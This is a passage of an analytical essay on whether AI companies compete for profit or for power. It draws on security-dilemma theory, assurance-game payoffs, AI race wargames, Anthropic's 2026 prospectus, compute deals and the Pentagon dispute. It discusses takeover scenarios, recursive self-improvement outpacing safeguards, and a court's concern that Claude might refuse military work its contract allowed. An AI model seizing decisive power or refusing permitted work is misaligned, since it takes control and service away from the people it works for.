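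Musk had the most trouble being believed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in July he announced his AI company, xAI. Whatever his reasons for signing, a pause would have helped a latecomer like xAI catch up. OpenAI's lawyer later called his lawsuit sabotage by a competitor.

Jervis explains why people with defensive motives often misread each other. Leaders who assume everyone can see their good intentions conclude that anyone who objects must be hostile. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggression. He said a nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. It apparently didn't occur to him that the Soviet Union might be afraid. The founder of an AI company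 who is sure he is protecting humanity can likewise mistake a rival's alarm for greed.

An AI company can't easily prove to its rivals that its intentions are good. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when attack and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. AI companies don't meet the first condition. A company could show that it was harmless by giving up its best models, but if its fears about its rivals were correct, it would then be unable to defend itself against them.

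Rivals can see even a generous offer as a trick. Hatz recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Competitors may be similarly suspicious of a leading AI company that asks everyone to slow down.

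The doubters may also be right. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the security dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. People also don't need to fear a dictatorship to start a competing company, since the prospect of profit is often enough. In 1957 eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor to start the chipmaker Fairchild, and in 1968 two of the eight left Fairchild to start Intel.

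The three AI foundings fit either explanation, but the founders' private letters about DeepMind and one another suggest that fear was a large part of why the first, OpenAI, was founded. OpenAI's founders got some of what they wanted, since Google does not have advanced AI to itself. But their decision added another company to the race, and two more followed.

### How much trust restraint needs

Jervis illustrates the problem with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters catch the stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will go after a rabbit before they do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player needs only to be assured that the others will cooperate. It belongs to the same family as the coordination game in which it is stable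 for both sides to hold back and also stable for both to accelerate.

Suppose two AI companies face these payoffs, with each number showing what the first company gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Each company does best when both hold back, so neither wants to take advantage of the other. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least two-thirds.

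Now suppose the company believes that whoever wins the race will rule the loser, so that being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0. Holding back is now worth 4p − 10(1 − p), or 14p − 10. This is at least 2 + p, the value of racing, only when p is 12/13 or more, about 0.92. A company that thought its rival 80% likely to hold back would have held back in the first case but would race in the second. It would race only because it now has more to lose if it holds back and its rival doesn't. It doesn't want power any more than before, and it would still prefer that both held back.

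The required trust keeps rising as the fear grows. If being left behind is worth −100, the required trust is 99%. Tan considers the extreme case in which players see coming second as infinitely bad, and then nothing short of certainty is enough.

More rivals make the problem harder. If there are four rivals deciding independently, and one of them racing is enough to leave the company behind, the company has to be about 90% sure that each one won't race in the milder game and 98% sure in the harsher one. Each rival is making the same calculation. A company that needs to be 92% sure its rival won't race has to ask whether the rival is 92% sure about the company, and voicing that doubt will probably make the rival less sure.

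Jervis points out that a state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to guess what the other side will do, because it can wait and then respond. An ordinary technology company can often wait too, since it can survive launching its copy of a rival's product a few months late, but a company that expects the first AGI to decide the whole competition can't.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a bleaker account, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma between economies. Each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ is positive and measures rivalry. Whoever pauses alone becomes less secure, so all of them race with as little attention to safety as they can. But the formula leaves out the benefit of avoiding a disaster. If the economies value that benefit enough, holding back together can become their first choice, and whether they do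 so depends on whether they trust each other.

Other changes to the payoffs can make restraint easier. In the harsher game, the required trust falls from 92% to 63% if holding back together is worth 10 instead of 4. It falls from 92% to 83% if racing together is worth −5 instead of 2 because it is very likely to end in disaster. If racing together is worse than being left behind, a company should hold back whatever its rival does. Brockman took this position in 2018, when he preferred losing to winning a reckless race.

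A company may also overlook the best option. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

Inspections can help, because they give each side evidence about the other. Splitting a large bargain into small steps can also help, because being cheated once then does little harm. Making losing less terrible is another remedy. A proposal in the 1970s offered white Rhodesians a guaranteed fair price for their property if they left the country. Jervis thought it would make them more likely to stay, since nobody would need to rush to get out first. The equivalent for AI companies would be a guarantee that the losers keep their independence, but only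 the winner could honour it.

### Why the winner can't promise to be kind

James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war harms both sides and a bargain could leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a declining rival may attack while it still can. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side can't offer enough now to make up for what it will take later.

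Suppose two companies share a market that earns 10 a year for ten years. The follower could fight this year, perhaps by suing the leader or lobbying the government to break it up. Fighting would secure the follower half of the total income but cost each side 10, leaving each with 40. If the follower waits a year, it will be too weak to fight, and the leader will keep all the income from then on. Both would do better if the leader paid the follower 4.5 a year for ten years, because the follower would get 45 and the leader 55. But if nothing can hold the leader to that promise, the follower can count on at most this year's 10, so it fights.

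This gives companies that are falling behind a reason to act early, even if the leader is friendly. Sutskever and Brockman used this reasoning when they refused to rely on Musk's promise to give up control later.

Technology might let a winner restrict its own use of power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses how states could assure one another that their AI development won't threaten anyone's sovereignty, particularly by undermining nuclear deterrents. Anthropic's instruction to Claude not to help anyone seize illegitimate power is a small step in that direction, but Anthropic can rewrite it. A rival would need a restriction that the winner couldn't remove and that the rival could verify.

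### What people do when they play the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which people act out a race to very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu.

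Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose two policy actions and decide which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen, and they may keep their choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced level of AI in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI.

When research was public in the games, the companies almost always began to race. They spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. The facilitators gave almost every team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns, and no team took it. In some games, players did pause before anyone reached that level, which often prevented a catastrophe.

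In quite a few games the runner-up attacked to stop the leader, which is consistent with the commitment problem. But the attacker was usually a bloc of a government and a company from the same country, such as China and Tencent. Agreements to slow down or build the AI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually cheated when the facilitator secretly asked each whether it would comply. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, even though everyone treated the race as winner-takes-all.

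In the games, players often objected to the suggestion that one company might get rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may have been realism or a failure of imagination, and mention the East India Company as a precedent for a company holding such power. Teams playing companies raced hard even though players often doubted that a company could rule the world, so fear of being ruled by one can't have been the whole explanation.

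These results are weak evidence about real companies. The same three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote up the lessons. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and they acknowledge that it is implicitly zero-sum. The players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America. Start-ups had no team of their own, although the facilitators say small start-ups were producing the best AI. A game also ends after a few hours, so a team that cheats on the last turn never has to deal with its former partners afterwards.

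The exercises show how informed people reason once they accept that the stakes are enormous, but not whether executives accept this. Surveys of experts don't settle this either. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe, with an estimated 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. But the definition covered races for both strategic and economic advantage, so an expert worried about either could have given the same answer.

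### Are companies enough like states?

Jervis was writing about states, and companies differ from them in ways that should weaken the dilemma. The most obvious is that a company can go bankrupt without being conquered. He argues that states can sometimes risk trusting each other because they are hard to destroy. Companies are much easier to destroy, which he would expect to make them more suspicious. But when a company fails, nobody has to obey the competitor that beat it. Jervis also suggests that a vulnerable state has reason to join a larger and safer one. Companies do this routinely, as DeepMind did when it sold itself to Google.

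A researcher who thinks a rival is about to win can also apply for a job there, and an investor can own shares in both companies. Few soldiers or taxpayers have such options in a war. People who move between companies also spread knowledge, which makes it harder for one company to get far ahead. Hatz cites Ord, who concluded from a study of the Manhattan Project that even with the security of Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

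Above all, companies have courts to enforce their agreements, so they don't live under anarchy in Jervis's sense. In the example of the market worth 10 a year, a judge could hold the leader to its promise of 4.5 a year, and the follower would have no reason to fight. Two companies could also agree to hold back, allow inspections and pay damages if they cheated, although competition law may forbid some such agreements.

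Someone who expects decisive advantage could reasonably reply that shares and contracts protect the loser only while the law can be enforced against the winner, and that the right to change jobs would mean little if AI had replaced the staff.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely the winner is to escape the law, but the law can make restraint a good deal easier even if it isn't certain to survive. In the assurance game, being left behind was worth 0 to a company that trusted the courts and −10 to one that expected to be ruled. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 90% chance that the law will still bind the winner. Being left behind is then worth −1 on average, and the company needs to be 75% confident that its rival will hold back. That is much closer to the 67% it needs when it trusts the courts than to the 92% it needs when it expects to be ruled. If the chance that the law will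 bind the winner is only 50%, the company needs to be 88% confident.

Someone who thinks subjection would be a hundred times worse, at −1,000, would need 92% trust even if they were 99% sure the law would hold. A leader like that is in a security dilemma with other companies, despite living under a working government. But very few business decisions rest on a 1% chance of subjection, and a leader who claims that theirs does should have to explain why the danger comes from a rival company and not from their own.

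The reply also leaves out what the protections can do while they still work. A leader who expects the courts to lose their power over the winner has a reason to race, but he also has a reason to sign binding agreements and accept inspectors now, and to support laws that would stop any company from reaching that position. OpenAI's founders did something like this in 2017, when they refused Musk because they thought refusing him later would be useless.

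## Do the companies' ownership, spending and deals fit a contest for power?

If AI companies are competing for power, it should affect how they share out votes, spend money and trade with one another. In the clearest cases, the two kinds of company would behave like this:

| | A profit-seeker would | A would-be sovereign would |
|---|---|---|
| **Voting control** | give up votes if that made its shares worth more | keep control even if that made its shares worth less |
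| **Spending** | spend only what it expects to earn back | spend whatever might help it win, even at an expected loss |
| **Prices** | charge whatever earns most in the long run | charge whatever funds its research or starves its rivals |
| **Withholding capabilities** | sell anything that is legal, safe and profitable to sell | keep its best systems for its own use |
| **Trade with rivals** | buy from them and sell to them at the right price | refuse to sell them anything that could help them win |

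Anthropic is the best test case because it had to publish its accounts and voting rules before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on October 26, 2026, and amended it several times in November. It priced the shares at $83 each on November 18, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, citing Reuters, called it the largest stock market debut on record. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the banks had also bought the extra 147 million shares offered to them, which brought the total raised to about $93.5 billion.

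### Who controls Anthropic

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the other classes. Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own, holds a single Class F share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elect and remove a majority of the board. Employees get Class E shares, which vote on only a few matters. Class N shares go mostly to business partners and have no vote.

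Neither the Class F nor the Class T share entitles its holder to any money. In most founder-controlled companies, the founder's extra votes come with shares he also profits from. Anthropic has separated the votes from the profits. The founders own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, but their share of the vote doesn't depend on that stake and nobody can dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. In principle they could sell most of their shares and still win every general vote.

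This looks like a preference for control over financial return, but only if the founders gave up money to keep control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Each 1% off the share price would cost the founders a combined $1.5 billion or so. But nobody can know what the shares would have sold for under ordinary voting rules, and there was no obvious discount. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, and the shares ended their first day at about $97.

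The founders also have to share their control. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei has one vote in seven. That would not suit someone who wanted to rule alone, and it is far from the "unilateral absolute control" that Sutskever and Brockman in 2017 feared Musk would get. The seven founders can still dominate the company together, and their number will fall as founders leave.

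The founders' 50.1% does not extend to the directors whom the trust elects. The trust itself cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but a board on which the trust's directors hold a majority could. Someone who wanted to rule would be unlikely to create a body that could remove him unless he knew he could overrule it.

It is unclear who can overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust arrangement. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which is not public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who went through the prospectus two days after it came out, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If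 he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when many employees agree with it.

Similarly, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week.

In early October, before the listing, loops counted seven seats on Anthropic's board. The trust was entitled to fill four of them, but one of the four was vacant. The other directors were the two Amodeis and one chosen by investors, so the trust's directors had only half the votes, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

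Anthropic has also arranged that once most of its founders have gone, the Class F share will lapse and directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. Companies once widely used staggered terms like these to stop hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs at least two elections to replace most of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* connects the arrangement with Anthropic's long-standing worry that AI could fall into authoritarian or nefarious hands. People who feared a rival's control would have much more reason to care who ran the company after they left than people who wanted power for themselves.

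Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if this reduced the near-term value of their shares. It added that the founders and the trust might have different interests from other shareholders. The founders also asked buyers not to think of the shares as a simple investment, according to the Greek business site Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

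These warnings are weaker evidence than they sound. They help protect Anthropic if disappointed shareholders sue, and the company gives up nothing until it acts on them. An ordinary company may also give up near-term value because it expects to earn more later. Even so, few companies tell investors that the founders cannot be outvoted and might put something else ahead of profit. Anthropic's founders want control that lasts after the company goes public and after they retire. That fits fear of misuse by others somewhat better than it fits personal ambition, though ambitious people would also describe themselves as, in the prospectus's words, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

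### Founder control at other companies

Founders of technology companies kept control of them long before anyone was racing to AGI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin took Google public in 2004 with insider shares that had ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg kept a majority of the votes when Facebook, now Meta, listed in 2012. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives Evan Spiegel of Snap as another example and says that such structures are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure.

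Founders' control of their AI company is therefore almost no evidence of whether they want power over anyone else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the *New York Times*. The family that owns the newspaper elects most of its directors through a special class of share, and defends this as a way to protect its journalism from shareholders who care only about money. Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own structure.

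Musk controls SpaceX, which owns his AI company, xAI. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk has the strongest record of wanting personal control of an AI company, because in 2017 he insisted on running OpenAI. But he has run his car and rocket companies the same way. His habit of taking charge predates his worries about AGI, and it would probably have led him to seek control of OpenAI whatever he expected AGI to do.

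At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation. Altman has no equivalent of the Class F share, so he has much less formal control than Anthropic's founders, although his return days after the board fired him in 2023 showed how little formal control could matter. If he were competing for power, he might want special voting rights before OpenAI lists its shares, which it has not yet done. One critic of the company told Fortune that if the structure lowered OpenAI's valuation, the company might ask the state attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement with it. If Altman sought that change to sell shares at a higher price, his motive would be profit.

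In June, OpenAI was also preparing to list. Axios thought it would probably publish its prospectus by the time Anthropic priced its shares, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all moving ahead with plans to list. By November, OpenAI was not expected to list until 2027 at the earliest. A company that wanted to hide its plans from rivals might stay private, because a public company has to publish its accounts every quarter. But OpenAI seems to have postponed that disclosure while still trying to raise money. Two people told Reuters that it was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic listed, and it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

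### Revenue, losses and computing commitments

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That loss was about 3% of revenue, small for a company growing so quickly, whereas a company that cared only about winning might be expected to spend everything it had.

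Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, not money spent, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed from investors using notes that convert into shares, and the charge arose because the shares it owed them rose in value as the company did.

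Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion. By his count, the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion in five years. This is hard to reconcile with a desperate struggle in which losing means subjection. However, much of the money was new, with $65 billion raised in May alone, and Anthropic may not have been able to buy chips as fast as it could raise funds.

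The commitments for future years are far bigger. In October, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The figure in the amended prospectus of November 10 was $900.9 billion, which includes leases and other purchases. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements that don't commit it to a fixed amount. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion.

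These sums look less reckless once they are spread over time. Some of the payments run to 2045, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. The average yearly payment is roughly 30% more than that, and Anthropic also has staff and other costs, so it needs to keep growing, but it doesn't need to win a contest for power to meet its commitments.

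Anthropic can also get out of some of its deals. According to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem, about $213.8 billion of the commitments either can be ended by Anthropic or a supplier or depend on conditions not yet met. A company seeking profit values such exits because demand might be lower than expected, but they would be less useful to a company that thought falling behind would leave it under others' control.

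AI companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to sign long contracts, because computing power bought at short notice can cost more. Anthropic ran short in the third quarter and had to secure $5 billion of computing power quickly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that this capacity cost significantly more than multi-year contracts would have, and that it was a main cause of the quarter's loss.

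Anthropic still depends on others in ways a sovereign would not. Newmoney reports that five customers accounted for 25% of its revenue in the first nine months. If two or three of them moved to OpenAI, Anthropic would have trouble meeting its commitments.

### What "closing the loop" means for investors

The prospectus contains one plan that goes well beyond selling software. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The belief behind this claim is close to the company's 2023 forecast of an uncatchable lead.

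Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, though writing code is only part of AI research. It also told them that new models might arrive too quickly to evaluate and safeguard, and that hard-to-detect flaws could pass from one model to the next, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

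This is good evidence that Anthropic expects a small difference in timing to matter a great deal, but much weaker evidence of a struggle over sovereignty. Anthropic described to investors the loss of its business, as any company would if a competitor were about to automate its main activity. A drug maker whose rival could design medicines in a week would also tell its shareholders that it had to find a way to do the same.

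Readers disagree about how unusual Anthropic's prospectus is. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* called it one of the wildest of the decade. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned the risk of extinction only briefly, tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and played down how much it would pay for safety. Part of the disagreement comes from different expectations, because Mowshowitz already knew Anthropic's views and most newspaper readers did not. A prospectus is in any case a poor place to look for ambition, because a company can be sued for misleading investors and so has every reason to dwell on dangers and very little reason to mention hopes of power.

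### Prices and products

OpenAI has cut the prices of its lower-cost models. It told investors that the cuts had increased usage and that more were possible, according to Reuters' sources. Companies normally compete for customers this way, and OpenAI presented the cuts as a success to investors who wanted a return on their money. A company trying to deprive its rivals of income would also cut prices, but it would have to keep them below its own costs for a long time, and its rivals would have to run out of money before it did. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before its listing and was in no danger of running out.

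Anthropic does not seem to be selling far below cost either. Its operating margin, excluding some expenses, was about 15% in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable, though Mowshowitz cites an earlier figure of 11% from Bloomberg.

Withholding products would be a more telling sign of a contest for power. In November, Anthropic released two variants of the same model. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and biomedical research can get Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says it restricts access to Mythos to prevent misuse, such as cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons.

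Anthropic sells Mythos, the stronger variant, only to outsiders who pass a check. It is probably giving up some revenue, since a company seeking profit would sell the model to more customers if it could do so safely. But a company seeking power would reserve its best system for its own research and operations. Anthropic, which has just sold $93.5 billion of shares, also has an interest in avoiding a disaster, because a biological attack planned with its product would ruin the company.

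Anthropic has also been trying to limit distillation, which brings it revenue but helps its competitors. A company seeking profit would have as much reason to do this as one seeking power, since a copied model threatens future profits as much as it threatens a lead.

### Selling computing power to a rival

The most surprising deal in the prospectus is with Musk's SpaceX. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion to use its Nvidia chips, under terms that run into 2029. Once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December, it will pay about $3.1 billion a month. Two years of those fees would roughly equal the $75 billion that SpaceX initially raised in its record listing.

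SpaceX's xAI competes directly with Anthropic. In 2016 Musk was very afraid of a DeepMind victory, but he is now renting Anthropic, one of his strongest competitors, the machines it needs to build more powerful AI.

The earlier example of two contests gives a rough idea of how much a company should charge to sell computing power to a rival. Suppose the sale cuts the seller's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. In the market contest, where winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 60, the sale lowers the seller's expected payoff by 4, so it should accept any fee above 4. In the power contest, where winning is still worth 100 but losing is worth −100, the same sale lowers the expected payoff by 20. The seller also keeps the fee only if it wins, because a victorious rival could take the money back, so it needs a fee of at least 50 (40% of 50 is 20). A seller that feared subjection would therefore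 charge more than twelve times as much for the same computing power, and would turn down most offers that an ordinary business would accept.

Musk could fear his rivals and still make the deal, for several reasons. SpaceX could spend the fees on newer chips and improve its chance of winning. Musk might also fear OpenAI and Google more than Anthropic, and see a stronger Anthropic as a way to hold them back. Or he might think that refusing would make no difference, because Anthropic would rent machines elsewhere. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports about $637 billion of contracts with named suppliers, and the SpaceX deal makes up less than a fifth of that total.

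This last explanation is weaker than it looks. Ten months at the full rate would cost $31 billion, more than two-fifths of all the payments Anthropic has to make in the year to September 2027. The company could not easily have found that much capacity elsewhere at short notice, and it had already paid a high price for $5 billion's worth.

The best reply is that Musk may have gained power over Anthropic by making it depend on him, if he has the right to end the agreement early. He could then collect the rent while Anthropic was merely a competitor and end the agreement if it came close to winning.

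But this would work only if he could tell in time. If he had to give three months' notice, that would probably be soon enough under steady progress. But if AI research accelerated towards a sudden take-off, the leader's advantage would stay small until very late. Even if he gave notice three months before the take-off, he would get his machines back only on the day it happened, and he couldn't take back the models that Anthropic had already trained on them. Someone who expected the winner to rule everyone else would be taking an enormous risk in exchange for rent.

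Fear explains Anthropic's side of the deal no better than it explains Musk's. Anthropic is paying Musk's company, a competitor, about $37 billion a year, which he can spend on beating it, and it relies on that company not to switch off the computers it rents. A company that expected contracts to stop mattering would want to own its data centres, or at least rent them from a company that wasn't a competitor.

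Google is in a similar position. It expects to sell Anthropic up to $114.5 billion of computing through 2033, and it was among the business partners that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Those shares would not protect Google if Anthropic became able to ignore the law.

So all three companies are acting as though courts will still enforce contracts and shares will still pay in the 2030s. Their leaders may have fears that don't show up in their contracts, but Musk, whatever he fears from an Anthropic victory, accepted a deal worth $37 billion a year that makes one more likely.

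### Why the size of the spending proves little

Tullock's model offers a rough check on the common claim that AI companies' vast spending suggests they are after more than money. With three equal rivals, each should spend two-ninths of the difference in value between winning and losing. If each spent the $451.6 billion that Anthropic has committed through 2030, that difference would have to be about $2 trillion.

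That prize is huge, but it is commercial. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting staff options, and more than $2 trillion at one point on its first day of trading. Investors who paid those prices were buying future profits and had no claim to any power Anthropic might gain. The true difference could also be smaller than $2 trillion, because much of the computing will serve paying customers and would be worth buying even without a race.

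The same spending could also come from a fear of missing out. Executives have reason to match their competitors' spending if they would lose their jobs for wrongly holding back but not for making the same mistake as everyone else. This could push a whole industry to overspend without anyone expecting a monopoly or an empire. The explanation is plausible because Anthropic has signed up for much of its capacity before anyone knows how much customers will want.

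The length of the contracts is also weak evidence of what a company expects. Anthropic's promise to pay suppliers until 2045 could mean that it expects an ordinary commercial future, but a company that expected to rule the world by 2030 might make the same promise because it would not expect to have to keep it.

### Evidence that would tell the two apart

The SpaceX deal will provide a much more informative test if Anthropic pulls well ahead of xAI. If Musk then ended the contract with no better-paying tenant waiting, he would give up about $3.1 billion a month to slow a rival down. That would be strong evidence of fear or ambition, although an ordinary competitor might do the same if it thought its own products would gain enough.

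If Anthropic's founders sold most of their shares once they could do so freely but kept the Class F vote, they would keep control without much financial return from it. That alone wouldn't show that they wanted power, because altruists who feared a takeover would do the same. How they used the vote would reveal more, especially if they joined with employees to overrule the trust. Doing so to launch a profitable product would suggest that they wanted money, while doing so to stop the trustees from appointing directors who might replace them would suggest that they wanted power.

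A long delay between building a model and selling it would also suggest a contest for power, if safety couldn't explain the delay. A company that had finished testing a profitable model but kept it for its own research would be giving up immediate sales to pursue a lead over its rivals. It might expect larger profits later, but that explanation would become less plausible the longer it held the model back and the less it told shareholders about its reasons.

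## Can companies contend for sovereignty while governments can overrule them?

SpaceX and Google can rely on their contracts with Anthropic because courts will enforce them. The government behind those courts can also tax, regulate or seize any of the three companies, or cut off their supplies. Musk and Amodei may fear each other's companies, but both men must obey federal courts. Their companies therefore don't live under anarchy, and it is hard to see how they could be competing for sovereignty.

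The US government used some of these powers against Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon declared the company a security risk, and the Commerce Department made it withdraw its best models. Anthropic may have been acting as an ordinary supplier, which can refuse a sale and lose the customer, or it may have been claiming public authority of its own by expecting the government to follow its decisions.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

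The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

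In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do either job reliably, and that a mistake in autonomous warfare could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible which existing law was not written to address.

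Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

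Amodei refused. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, but also that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. "WE will decide the fate of our Country," he wrote. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that the ban, read literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needed to survive.

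The formal designation in early March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given it no proper chance to respond first, though she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and nobody had disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She also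 noted that a senior Pentagon official had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract on March 4, the day after the designation.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court voted two to one to uphold the designation. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It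 thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military work that the contract allowed.

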